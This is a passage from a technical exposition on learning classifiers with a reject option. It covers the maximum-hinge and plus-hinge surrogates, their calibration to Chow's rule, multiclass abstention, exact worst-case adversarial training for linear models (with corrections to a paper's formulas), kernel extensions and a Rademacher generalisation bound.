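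Convergence is slower for richer classes. If the logarithm of the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the class grows like $\delta^{-p}$, with $p$ at most 2, the exponent becomes $(1+\gamma)/\bigl(1 + (1+\gamma)(1+p)\bigr)$. The theorem's bound also includes a term equal to twice the excess surrogate risk of the best function in the class, which does not shrink with more data.

### From the reject-option loss to two convex bounds

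A classifier-rejector pair needs a surrogate loss in two variables. The product of a hinge for the classifier and a hinge for the rejector imitates $\mathbf{1}\{yf \le 0\}\mathbf{1}\{r > 0\}$ but is not convex in general, so Cortes and colleagues avoid it in four steps.

The two terms of the reject-option loss are never both positive, so their sum equals their maximum:

$$\ell_c = \max\bigl\{\mathbf{1}\{yf \le 0\}\mathbf{1}\{r > 0\},\; c\,\mathbf{1}\{r \le 0\}\bigr\}.$$

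An accepted error means that $yf \le 0$ and $-r < 0$, so $\max(yf, -r) \le 0$. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so $(yf - r)/2 \le 0$. This replaces the two conditions with a single condition on a linear combination of $yf$ and $r$.

Multiplying by a constant $a > 0$ does not change the sign, and neither does multiplying $r$ by $b > 0$ in the rejection term. That leaves

$$\ell_c \le \max\bigl\{\mathbf{1}\{\tfrac{a}{2}(yf - r) \le 0\},\; c\,\mathbf{1}\{br \le 0\}\bigr\}.$$

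Finally, the hinge bounds each indicator, since $\mathbf{1}\{u \le 0\} \le \max\{0, 1-u\}$. The result is the maximum hinge,

$$L_{\max}(f, r; x, y) = \max\Bigl\{0,\; 1 + \frac{a}{2}\bigl(r - yf\bigr),\; c\,(1 - br)\Bigr\}.$$

Adding the two hinges instead of taking the larger gives the plus hinge,

$$L_{+}(f, r; x, y) = \max\Bigl\{0,\; 1 + \frac{a}{2}\bigl(r - yf\bigr)\Bigr\} + \max\bigl\{0,\; c\,(1 - br)\bigr\}.$$

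With the same constants, the plus hinge is never below the maximum hinge, because a sum of two non-negative numbers is at least the larger one. The derivation thus gives $\ell_c \le L_{\max} \le L_+$. Both hinge losses are convex in $(f, r)$, because for a fixed label each expression inside the braces is affine in $f$ and $r$, and maxima and sums of convex functions are convex. If $f$ and $r$ are linear models, the training losses are also convex in the weights.

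The table evaluates both at $c = 0.2$, $a = 1$ and $b = 5/3$.

| $yf$ | $r$ | Outcome | $\ell_c$ | $1 + \frac{1}{2}(r - yf)$ | $c(1 - br)$ | Maximum hinge | Plus hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | accepted, right | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | accepted, right | 0 | 2 | −0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | accepted, wrong | 1 | 2 | −0.13 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | rejected | 0.2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
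| −1 | −1 | rejected | 0.2 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 1.53 |

The averaging step causes the two oddest rows. In the second, the pair accepts the input and labels it correctly, yet both surrogates equal 2, the same as for the accepted error below it. Both depend on how the margin compares with $r$ and are zero only if $r \ge 1/b$ and $yf \ge r + 2/a$, so a confident acceptance requires an even more confident label. In the last row, the pair rejects the input and its label is not used, but both surrogates are larger because the label would have been wrong.

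### Which constants make them follow Chow's rule

Any positive $a$ and $b$ give a convex upper bound, but the choice matters for calibration. Cortes and colleagues prove it for the maximum hinge with

$$a = 1, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1-2c},$$

where $f$ and $r$ range over all measurable functions. Their proof fixes an input and minimises the expected loss over the two numbers $f(x)$ and $r(x)$, by solving a linear program for each of seven linear pieces. The best pair $(f, r)$ is $(3-2c,\; 1-2c)$ when $\eta > 1-c$ and $(-(3-2c),\; 1-2c)$ when $\eta < c$. In between it is $(0,\; -2(1-c)(1-2c))$. At $c = 0.2$ these are $(2.6, 0.6)$, $(-2.6, 0.6)$ and $(0, -0.96)$. The smallest expected loss is $3-2c$ times that of Chow's rule.

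They prove no such theorem for the plus hinge, and the same constants do not work for it. To see this, suppose that +1 is the likelier label and let $q = 1-\eta$ be the probability that it is wrong. For a given $r$ between $-2/a$ and $1/b$, the best $f$ is $r + 2/a$, which brings the hinge for the likelier label down to zero and leaves $2 + ar$ for the other. The expected plus hinge is then

$$q\,(2 + ar) + c\,(1 - br),$$

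a straight line in $r$ with slope $aq - bc$. If the slope is negative, the minimum is at $r = 1/b$ and the pair accepts. If it is positive, the minimum is at $r = -2/a$ and the pair rejects. Values of $r$ outside this range only add to the loss. So the plus hinge rejects when $q > bc/a$, and it follows Chow's rule only if $b = a$.

For the maximum hinge, lowering the first term for the likelier label below $c(1-br)$ brings no benefit. The corresponding expression is

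$$(1 - 2q)\,c\,(1 - br) + q\,(2 + ar),$$

with slope $aq - bc(1-2q)$. The pair rejects when $q > bc/(a + 2bc)$, and this threshold equals $c$ only if $b = a/(1-2c)$. That confirms the constants of Cortes and colleagues, and it also rules out any choice that calibrates both losses at once.

Using one hinge's parameters in the other shifts the rejection threshold substantially. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1/(1-2c)$, the plus hinge rejects only when $q$ exceeds $c/(1-2c)$. At $c = 0.2$ that threshold is 0.33 instead of 0.2, so the classifier answers on an input with a 30% chance of error. When $c \geq 1/4$, the threshold is at least 1/2, and since $q$ is never more than 1/2, minimising the plus hinge never requires a rejection. With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, the maximum hinge rejects too early, starting at $q = 0.14$.

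Cortes and colleagues also bound the excess risk of the maximum hinge. For the calibrated constants,

$$R(f, r) - R^* \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-c)(1-2c)}\,\bigl(R_{\max}(f, r) - R_{\max}^*\bigr),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the expected maximum hinge. The constant is 2.08 at $c = 0.2$ and grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1/2. Comparing it directly with the $2c$ of the generalised hinge would be misleading, because the two surrogates have different scales. In relative terms, a surrogate risk 1% above its minimum guarantees a reject-option risk within 5.4% of the optimum at $c = 0.2$, against 2% for the generalised hinge.

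### Limited families and experiments

These theorems assume that $f$ and $r$ can be any functions. Cortes and colleagues state one result for restricted families. If the family contains every positive multiple of each of its classifiers, and some pair in it accepts every input and labels it correctly, then the reject-option risk approaches zero as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum within the family.

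Their proof requires the surrogate to vanish as $yf$ grows while $r$ stays fixed. Neither hinge does this when $r < 1/b$, because $c(1-br)$ stays positive, and the conclusion can fail. For example, with the constants in the table, a family could contain two rejectors, one equal to 0.06 everywhere and the other equal to 0.6 on 90% of inputs and −0.6 on the rest. Combined with a perfect classifier scaled up far enough, the first has a surrogate risk of $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and the second has $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. Minimising the surrogate risk therefore selects the second, which rejects a tenth of the inputs unnecessarily. If the family also contained positive multiples of its rejectors, multiplying the first by 10 would bring the surrogate risk to zero.

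In experiments on seven small public data sets, the maximum hinge usually beat the generalised hinge. At $c = 0.25$ it lowered the average reject-option loss from 0.158 to 0.043 on skin-colour data and from 0.241 to 0.171 on diabetes data. The improvement was statistically significant on five of the seven sets. On one of the other two, which contained liver-disorder data, the maximum hinge rejected 98% of inputs and had a slightly higher loss, 0.248 against 0.236.

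The two methods differ both in their surrogate loss and in whether they learn a separate rejector. The rejector probably accounts for much of the gain, since the learned rejection regions were not confined to the area near the decision boundary. When Cortes and colleagues adjusted the generalised hinge's threshold so that both methods rejected equally often, the generalised hinge still had a higher error on accepted inputs on every dataset, for example 11.2% against 4.3% on the diabetes data.

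The maximum hinge also did slightly better on average than the plus hinge, which they attribute to the maximum hinge being the tighter bound. Poorly matched $a$ and $b$ would also make the plus hinge do worse.

### More than two classes

Extending the classifier-rejector pair to many classes was difficult. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019) found that training the two together failed in experiments, while rejecting based on a single classifier's confidence worked, particularly with the cross-entropy loss. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* later answered the open question of whether any calibrated surrogate for the pair exists.

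The obstacle appears in a simple surrogate of the form $\ell\,e^{r} + \psi(c)\,e^{-r}$, where $\ell$ is an ordinary multi-class loss and $\psi(c)$ is a penalty for rejecting. At a given input, the best $r$ is positive exactly when the expected value of $\ell$ is below $\psi(c)$. Chow's rule accepts when the most likely label is wrong with probability below $c$. To match this rule, the smallest expected $\ell$ has to depend only on that probability. This holds with two classes, because one probability determines the other, but it can fail with three. The most likely label has a 50% chance of being wrong under both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but the smallest expected cross-entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.04 for the second.

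*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* proves that three losses meet the requirement. One is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the true label. Neural networks are awkward to train with any of the three. A two-stage method avoids this by training the classifier with any standard loss, freezing it, and then fitting $r$ to predict whether the classifier's chance of error is below $c$.

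In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) study the formulation that adds a score for a rejection label. Their surrogate is a standard loss on the true label plus $1-c$ times the same loss on the rejection label. In their experiments on three image data sets, training in two stages did better than training all the scores together.

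Both papers prove $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds, which compare a model with the best one in a given family $\mathcal{H}$ instead of the best of all functions. With $\Delta$ for the excess risk over the best in the family, they have the form

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} + M_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \Gamma\bigl(\Delta_{\text{surrogate}} + M_{\text{surrogate}}\bigr),$$

where $\Gamma$ is an increasing function. The minimisability gap $M$ is the difference between the lowest risk in the family and the risk one would get by choosing the best member separately at each input. It is zero if the family contains all functions and usually positive otherwise, so even a perfect minimiser of the surrogate may be left with a non-zero bound.

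The strength of the guarantee also depends on $\Gamma$, which Mao and colleagues show is $\Gamma(t) = \sqrt{2(2-c)\,t}$ for the logarithmic loss. With $c = 0.2$ and no gaps, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess reject-option risk is at most 0.19. For comparison, rejecting every input has a total risk of 0.2. Mao's thesis brings these results together and extends the bounds to regression and to systems that can pass an input to one of several experts.

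## Computing the worst case exactly for linear models

Finding the worst perturbation is usually the harder step of adversarial training. Kato and colleagues note that finding adversarial examples for a neural network is NP-hard. For linear models, a short formula gives the worst perturbation exactly, which turns the min-max problem into an ordinary convex minimisation. Kato and colleagues' generalisation bound also depends on this formula.

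Let $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$ and $r(x) = \langle v, x\rangle$, where $\langle w, x\rangle = \sum_j w_j x_j$ is the weighted sum of the $D$ coordinates of the input. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$.

### How far an attacker can move a linear score

Take any linear score $\langle u, x\rangle$ and write the perturbed input as $x' = x + \delta$. Since no $\delta_j$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size,

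$$\langle u, x + \delta\rangle = \langle u, x\rangle + \sum_{j} u_j\delta_j \;\le\; \langle u, x\rangle + \varepsilon\sum_j |u_j|.$$

The attacker can reach this limit by adding $\varepsilon$ to each coordinate with a positive weight and subtracting it from each coordinate with a negative one. The sum of the absolute weights is the $\ell_1$ norm, so

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle u, x'\rangle = \langle u, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|u\|_1 .$$

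The lowest reachable score is $\langle u, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|u\|_1$, by the same argument with the signs flipped. With weights $(3, -1, 0.5)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can shift the score by up to 0.45 in either direction, whatever the input. The best perturbation depends only on the weights. The fast gradient sign method produces this same perturbation, so it is exact for a linear score but only approximate for a network.

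Kato and colleagues derive this case only, crediting the method to work by Yin and colleagues from 2019. The formula for other attacks uses the dual norm, which is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can add to the score:

$$\|u\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\langle u, \delta\rangle, \qquad \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\langle u, x'\rangle = \langle u, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|u\|_* .$$

The equation on the right follows from the definition, because a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$ times one of size 1. If the attack is limited in Euclidean length, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $u$, and the best perturbation points along $u$. If the limit applies to the total change across all coordinates (the $\ell_1$ norm), the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest weight in absolute value, so the dual norm is $\max_j |u_j|$. In general, the dual of $\ell_p$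 is $\ell_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

The choice of norm matters most in high dimensions. Suppose a score has 10,000 weights, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Its $\ell_1$ norm is 100 and its Euclidean norm is 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a coordinate-wise attack shifts the score by 5, while a Euclidean attack shifts it by 0.05. However, the coordinate-wise attack is also much larger in Euclidean length, since changing all 10,000 coordinates by 0.05 moves the input a distance of 5.

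For an ordinary linear classifier, the lowest margin the attacker can reach is $y\langle w, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Doubling all the weights doubles both terms, so larger scores alone cannot make a classifier robust. The weight has to go on features that increase the first term more than the second.

### The worst-case maximum hinge

The maximum hinge and the plus hinge are built from the same two expressions. Call them the label term $g$ and the rejection term $h$:

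$$g(x') = 1 + \frac{a}{2}\bigl(r(x') - yf(x')\bigr), \qquad h(x') = c\,\bigl(1 - b\,r(x')\bigr).$$

For linear models, $r(x') - yf(x') = \langle v - yw,\, x'\rangle$, so both terms are linear in the perturbed input and the formula above applies to each. Their largest values are

$$g^* = 1 + \frac{a}{2}\Bigl(\langle v - yw,\, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|v - yw\|_1\Bigr),$$

$$h^* = c\,\Bigl(1 - b\langle v, x\rangle + b\,\varepsilon\|v\|_1\Bigr).$$

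The attacker maximises the rejection term by lowering the rejector's score, and the label term by raising that score relative to the margin, which makes the pair appear to accept too readily. A single perturbed input may not maximise both terms.

The conflict does not affect the maximum hinge. Its worst case is a maximum over inputs of a maximum over terms, and the order of two maxima does not matter. (The largest number in a table is the same whether one looks for the largest entry row by row or column by column.) Hence

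$$\max_{x'}\ \max\{0,\, g(x'),\, h(x')\} = \max\{0,\, g^*,\, h^*\}.$$

This equality holds for any $f$ and $r$. We need linearity only to calculate $g^*$ and $h^*$. The maximum hinge is at least as large as the reject-option loss at every input, so its worst case is at least as large as the adversarial reject-option loss.

### The worst-case plus hinge

The plus hinge adds the two terms after replacing negative values with zero. Writing $z_+$ for $\max\{0, z\}$, it is $g_+ + h_+$. Kato and colleagues bound its worst case by letting the attacker maximise each term separately:

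$$\max_{x'}\bigl\{g(x')_+ + h(x')_+\bigr\} \;\le\; (g^*)_+ + (h^*)_+ .$$

The right-hand side is the loss under an attacker who can use different perturbed inputs for the label term and the rejection term. The real attacker has to use the same input for both, so the bound can be higher than the true worst-case loss.

For hinge losses this relaxation is unnecessary, as a short calculation shows. Each of $g_+$ and $h_+$ is the larger of two options, so their sum is the largest of the four combinations:

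$$g_+ + h_+ = \max\{g + h,\; g,\; h,\; 0\}.$$

The sum $g + h$ is also linear in $x'$. Its weight vector is $u = \bigl(\tfrac{a}{2} - bc\bigr)v - \tfrac{a}{2}\,yw$, so its largest value is

$$(g+h)^* = 1 + c + \langle u, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|u\|_1 .$$

Exchanging the maxima as before gives the exact worst-case plus hinge, $\max\{(g+h)^*,\, g^*,\, h^*,\, 0\}$. It requires computing one more norm than the bound from separate attacks does.

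The difference between the bound and the exact value is easy to quantify when $g^*$ and $h^*$ are both positive. Let $p = \tfrac{a}{2}(v - yw)$ and $q = -bcv$ be the weight vectors of the two terms. On a coordinate where $p_j$ and $q_j$ have the same sign, the same change increases both terms. Where the signs differ, separate attacks overstate what the attacker can add to $g + h$ by $2\varepsilon\min\{|p_j|, |q_j|\}$. The total overstatement grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ at first, then more slowly once the attacker does better by maximising one term and letting the other fall to zero. The bound is never more than twice the exact value, because $g^*$ and $h^*$ are each at most the exact value.

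Kato and colleagues state their bound for general convex losses, including some, such as the logistic loss, that do not split into four linear pieces. The exact worst case for a linear pair is still computable. The surrogate depends on $x'$ only through the two numbers $\langle v - yw, x'\rangle$ and $\langle v, x'\rangle$. As $x'$ ranges over the allowed inputs, these numbers fill a polygon with at most $2D$ corners. A convex function on a polygon is largest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough.

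### A one-dimensional example

Let $x = 0.2$, $y = +1$, $w = 1$, $v = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the attacker can reach any point from −0.3 to 0.7. Take $c = 0.25$, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, which are the calibrated constants for the maximum hinge without an attacker. The label term is then $1 + 0.5x'$ and the rejection term is $0.25 - x'$.

| $x'$ | Label term | Rejection term | Maximum hinge | Plus hinge | Reject-option loss |
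|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | −0.45 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.40 | 0.25 |

The worst-case maximum hinge is 1.35, at $x' = 0.7$. The worst-case plus hinge is 1.40, at $x' = -0.3$. Attacking the two terms of the plus hinge separately gives an upper bound of $1.35 + 0.55 = 1.90$, which no single input can produce because it adds the label term at 0.7 to the rejection term at −0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exact worst-case plus hinge would be 1.20 and the bound 1.30.

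The true worst-case loss is only 0.25. The classifier and the rejector both change sign at zero, so the pair rejects every point it would mislabel, and the attacker can force a rejection but not an error. At $x' = 0.7$, where the maximum hinge peaks, the pair accepts the input and labels it correctly. The surrogate is high there because, as in the case without an attacker, it penalises any margin that is not well above the rejector's score. "Exact" therefore refers to the surrogate's worst case, and the perturbation that attains it may do no harm under the true loss.

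For a linear pair, one can also calculate the adversarial reject-option loss itself after training. The loss is 1 if some allowed input has $yf(x') \le 0$ and $r(x') > 0$. Such an input exists exactly when the maximum of $\langle v, x'\rangle$ over the allowed inputs with $y\langle w, x'\rangle \le 0$ is positive, and a small linear program computes this maximum. If the maximum is not positive, the loss is $c$ when $\langle v, x\rangle \le \varepsilon\|v\|_1$ and 0 otherwise. Evaluation therefore takes little compute, although training still needs the surrogate.

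### The training problem

Kato and colleagues prove their generalisation bound for the separate-attack loss, but they train with the maximum hinge. The corresponding problem introduces a variable $\xi_i$ for the loss on each of the $n$ training examples and penalises large weights, as a support vector machine does:

$$\min_{w,\,v,\,\xi}\ \ \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda'}{2}\|v\|_2^2 + \sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i$$

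subject to, for every $i$,

$$\xi_i \ge 1 + \frac{a}{2}\Bigl(\langle v - y_iw,\, x_i\rangle + \varepsilon\|v - y_iw\|_1\Bigr),$$

$$\xi_i \ge c\,\Bigl(1 - b\langle v, x_i\rangle + b\,\varepsilon\|v\|_1\Bigr), \qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

At the optimum, each $\xi_i$ equals the worst-case maximum hinge on example $i$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the problem that Cortes and colleagues solve without an attacker, except that they add constant offsets to $f$ and $r$.

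Each constraint bounds $\xi_i$ from below by a linear function of the weights plus a positive multiple of a norm, which is convex. The whole problem is therefore convex, and training no longer needs an attack step.

The norms add little to the computation. Because $y_i$ is either +1 or −1, only $\|v - w\|_1$, $\|v + w\|_1$ and $\|v\|_1$ occur, however many examples there are. One can replace $\|v\|_1$ with $\sum_j t_j$, where the new variables $t_j$ satisfy $-t_j \le v_j \le t_j$. Doing the same for the other two norms gives a quadratic program with linear constraints. Under a Euclidean attack, the norms are Euclidean and the problem becomes a second-order cone program, which standard software also solves. To train with the exact plus hinge instead, one adds the constraint that $\xi_i$ is at least $(g+h)^*$ on example $i$, which is convex for the same reason.

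The norm terms resemble penalties added to a loss to keep weights small, but they are inside the hinge. An example whose label and rejection terms stay below zero under every allowed attack therefore adds nothing to the loss, even if the norms are large.

Without an offset, $r(-x) = -r(x)$, so the rejector has to reject at least one of any two opposite inputs. An offset removes this constraint and leaves the norms unchanged, because the attacker cannot alter a constant. If a program implements the offset as an extra feature that always equals 1, the norms must exclude that feature's weight.

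### Two slips in the published formulas

The formulas that Kato and colleagues print differ from the ones above in two places. One is in the rejector's worst case, where they use the classifier's weights $w$ even though they define the rejector as a linear function with its own weights $v$. In the notation used here, they give the largest value of $-b\,r(x')$ as $-b(\langle w, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1)$. Applying the formula for a linear score to $-b\langle v, x'\rangle$ gives $-b(\langle v, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|v\|_1)$.

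In the example above, the printed version lowers the largest rejection term from 0.55 to 0.40. Its effect on training would be worse, because the rejection term would no longer depend on the rejector and the loss would therefore not discourage rejecting inputs. The term would also push the classifier towards positive scores whatever the true label.

The other slip is in the training problem, where Kato and colleagues print the norm terms with the wrong sign. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ times the norm gives the lowest value a linear score can take within the allowed range, so the constraints as printed would describe an attacker who helps the learner.

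They would also make the problem non-convex, because a linear function minus a norm is concave. With the numbers from the example, the reversed rejection constraint is

$$\xi \ge 0.25\,\bigl(1 - 0.4v - |v|\bigr).$$

At $v = 2$ the right-hand side is −0.45, and at $v = -2$ it is −0.05, so both points allow $\xi = 0$. If the problem were convex, their midpoint $v = 0$ would also allow $\xi = 0$, but the constraint there requires $\xi \ge 0.25$, so the problem is not convex. The reversed label constraint does not change this conclusion, because setting $w = 10$ satisfies it at all three points. The quadratic-program version would fail altogether, because a solver could make the variables $t_j$ arbitrarily large and bring the loss to zero without learning anything.

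Both errors look typographical. Kato and colleagues give the correct signs earlier in the paper, in their expression for the worst-case risk, and the correct weights follow from their definition of the rejector. An implementation should use the corrected constraints.

### Experiments on four small data sets

Kato and colleagues tested their method, ATRO, on four small data sets. ATRO combines adversarial training with the maximum hinge loss. They compared it with adversarial training without a reject option, the maximum hinge without adversarial training, and a support vector machine, which uses neither. The errors below are for *australian*, a credit-approval data set that Cortes and colleagues had also used, with $c = 0.2$, a training radius of 0.001 and a test attack radius of 0.01.

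| | No reject option | Reject option |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.527 (support vector machine) | 0.492 (maximum hinge) |
| Adversarial training | 0.237 | 0.131 (ATRO) |

Adding a reject option to ordinary training barely helped, which fits the earlier point that a rejector trained without an attacker may accept the inputs that fool the classifier. Adversarial training more than halved the error. Adding the reject option to it reduced the error by a further 0.106, with ATRO rejecting 15.1% of the inputs. ATRO was the only one of the four methods to do better than rejecting everything, which would give a loss of 0.2.

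That comparison assumes that the reported error includes the cost of rejections. The paper never defines its "Err" column, but it appears to include this cost, because in the rows where a method rejected every input, the reported error equals the rejection cost (0.200 in one case and 0.300 in another). An error rate that ignored rejections would be zero or undefined in those rows.

On this reading, ATRO's rejections account for $0.2 \times 0.151 = 0.030$ of its 0.131. The remaining 0.101 comes from wrong labels on about 12% of the inputs it accepted. If 0.131 were instead the share of all inputs that ATRO mislabelled, adding the rejection cost would bring its loss to 0.161, still well below 0.237. Both definitions therefore give the same ranking on this data set, but the size of the improvement differs. Cortes and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by reporting the rejection loss, the rejection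 rate and the error on accepted inputs separately.

The advantage disappeared under a stronger attack. At a radius of 0.1, a hundred times the training radius, all four methods had an error of 0.553. For ATRO this is much worse than rejecting everything. The agreement to three decimal places is also odd, since the four models were trained differently. They may all have been producing the same output, such as a single label for every input, with the two reject-option methods no longer rejecting anything.

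The training objective does not cover the result at 0.01, because the worst-case hinge at radius 0.001 does not bound the loss under an attack ten times larger. ATRO's low error at 0.01 is therefore an empirical finding about one data set. A more informative test would train and attack at the same radius and compare the measured loss with the exact adversarial reject-option loss, which can be computed for a linear pair.

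### Kernel features and changes to the input

These experiments used a Gaussian kernel, which complicates the claim that the worst case is exact. A Gaussian-kernel model can be written as a weighted sum of features,

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j\,k(x, z_j), \qquad k(x, z) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|x - z\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr),$$

where the $z_j$ are fixed points, typically training inputs, and $\sigma$ is the kernel's width. The model is linear in its weights and in its features, but not in the input. If $x$ in the closed form stands for the feature vector, the formula gives the exact worst case for an attacker who can change each feature separately by up to $\varepsilon$. An attacker who changes the input cannot do that, since moving the input changes all of the features together.

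*Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021) points out that the kernel maps a ball of allowed inputs to an irregular shape in feature space, which makes a closed form hard to obtain. The paper relies on a 2009 theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that connects perturbations of the input with perturbations in feature space.

The connection is easy to derive for the Gaussian kernel. Let $\varphi$ be the feature map for which $k(x, z) = \langle\varphi(x), \varphi(z)\rangle$. Then

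$$\|\varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\|^2 = k(x, x) + k(x', x') - 2k(x, x') = 2 - 2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|x'-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

An input change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ thus moves the feature vector by at most $\sqrt{2 - 2e^{-\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2}}$, which is close to $\varepsilon/\sigma$ for small changes. Applying the dual-norm formula to a feature-space ball of that radius gives an upper limit on the effect of any allowed input change. A similar limit holds for the features $k(x, z_j)$ taken one at a time, because the Gaussian is never steeper than $0.607/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, for example, a feature radius of 0.001 covers every input change of Euclidean length up to about 0.0016.

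These limits can far exceed the actual fall in the score. For example, a one-dimensional model with $\sigma = 1$ that adds the features for the points 0 and 2 has a score of 1.213 at $x = 1$. Moving the input by 0.1 towards either point raises one feature and lowers the other by almost the same amount, so the score falls by only about 0.00001. The feature-by-feature limit allows a fall of 0.12, and the feature-space ball allows 0.15. The midpoint is an extreme case, but the same problem arises elsewhere because most combinations of feature changes do not correspond to any input.

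*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) also describes the bound of Xu and colleagues as often too conservative, and calls adversarial training of kernel models an open problem. Its method perturbs the input and minimises a convex upper bound on the resulting loss, so it is not exact either. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) instead use the feature attack as the objective. This lets them solve the inner maximisation exactly, and they establish conditions under which the resulting problem is a relaxation of the input-attack problem.

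Kato and colleagues do not say whether their radii of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 apply to the inputs or to the kernel features. If they apply to the features, the training loss matches the attack but includes perturbations that no change to the input could produce. If they apply to the inputs, the closed form does not give the worst case under the attack used in the tests.

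## The generalisation bound for linear models

The closed form for linear models gives the worst-case surrogate loss on every training example. A low average over the training set is useful only if the loss is also low on new inputs, which an attacker will also perturb. Kato and colleagues bound the difference between the two losses by adapting earlier work on ordinary linear classifiers under attack. Their printed theorem has several wrong constants, and its left-hand side is not the quantity the proof bounds. But the method is sound, and a few changes give a correct bound.

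### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures the richness of a class of functions by how well it can fit random signs. For a class $\mathcal H$ and a sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, it is

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H) = \mathbb E_\sigma\Bigl[\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,h(z_i)\Bigr],$$

where the signs $\sigma_i$ are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1.

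The standard bound applies this to a class of losses. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R(h) \;\le\; R_n(h) + 2\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the true risk and $R_n$ the training risk. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the proof into concentration, symmetrisation and a reduction to Rademacher complexity. Replacing one example changes the largest gap $R(h) - R_n(h)$ by at most $1/n$, so this gap is close to its average with high probability. To bound the average, one replaces the true risk with the risk on a second, imaginary sample. Swapping the $i$th examples of the two samples leaves the distribution unchanged, which allows a random sign in front of each difference. Each sample then contributes one Rademacher complexity,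 hence the factor 2.

Another version of the bound replaces $\mathfrak R_S$ with its average over all samples and has the smaller last term $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.017 in the version above and 0.005 in this version.

For losses between 0 and $B$, *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) multiplies both extra terms by $B$. Dividing the losses by $B$, applying the bound and multiplying the result by $B$ shows that only the last term needs this factor. The unneeded factor loosens the bound when $B > 1$ and makes it smaller than the proof allows when $B < 1$. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which uses losses between 0 and 4, correctly applies the factor only to the last term.

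### What an attack adds

Let $\mathcal F$ be the linear functions $\langle w, x\rangle$ with $\|w\|_p \le W$, and let $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The best weights for a given set of signs line up with the signed sum of the inputs, so

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F) = \frac{W}{n}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\Bigr\|_q .$$

If $p = 2$ and every input has length at most $M$, this is at most $WM/\sqrt n$. This bound depends on the dimension $D$ only through the lengths of the inputs.

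Under a coordinate-wise attack of radius $\varepsilon$, the lowest margin is $y\langle w, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Yin and colleagues compare the class $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ of these worst-case margins with $\mathcal F$. Their theorem is

$$\max\Bigl\{\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F),\ k\,\frac{\varepsilon W D^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Bigr\} \;\le\; \mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F}) \;\le\; \mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F) + \frac{\varepsilon W D^{1/q}}{\sqrt n},$$

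for some constant $k$ between 0 and 1 that depends on nothing else. The attack therefore never lowers the complexity, and it raises it by at most $\varepsilon W D^{1/q}/\sqrt n$.

To derive the upper bound, let $s = \frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i$ be the average sign. For given weights, the attack lowers every margin by the same amount, so it contributes $-\varepsilon s\|w\|_1$ to the signed average. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so maximising this contribution separately from the rest gives an upper bound. The maximum occurs at $w = 0$ if $s$ is positive, and at the largest possible $\|w\|_1$ if $s$ is negative. That largest value is $WD^{1/q}$, which occurs when all $D$ weights have the same size. The expected size of $s$ satisfies $\mathbb E|s| \le 1/\sqrt n$, because $\mathbb E[s^2] = 1/n$.

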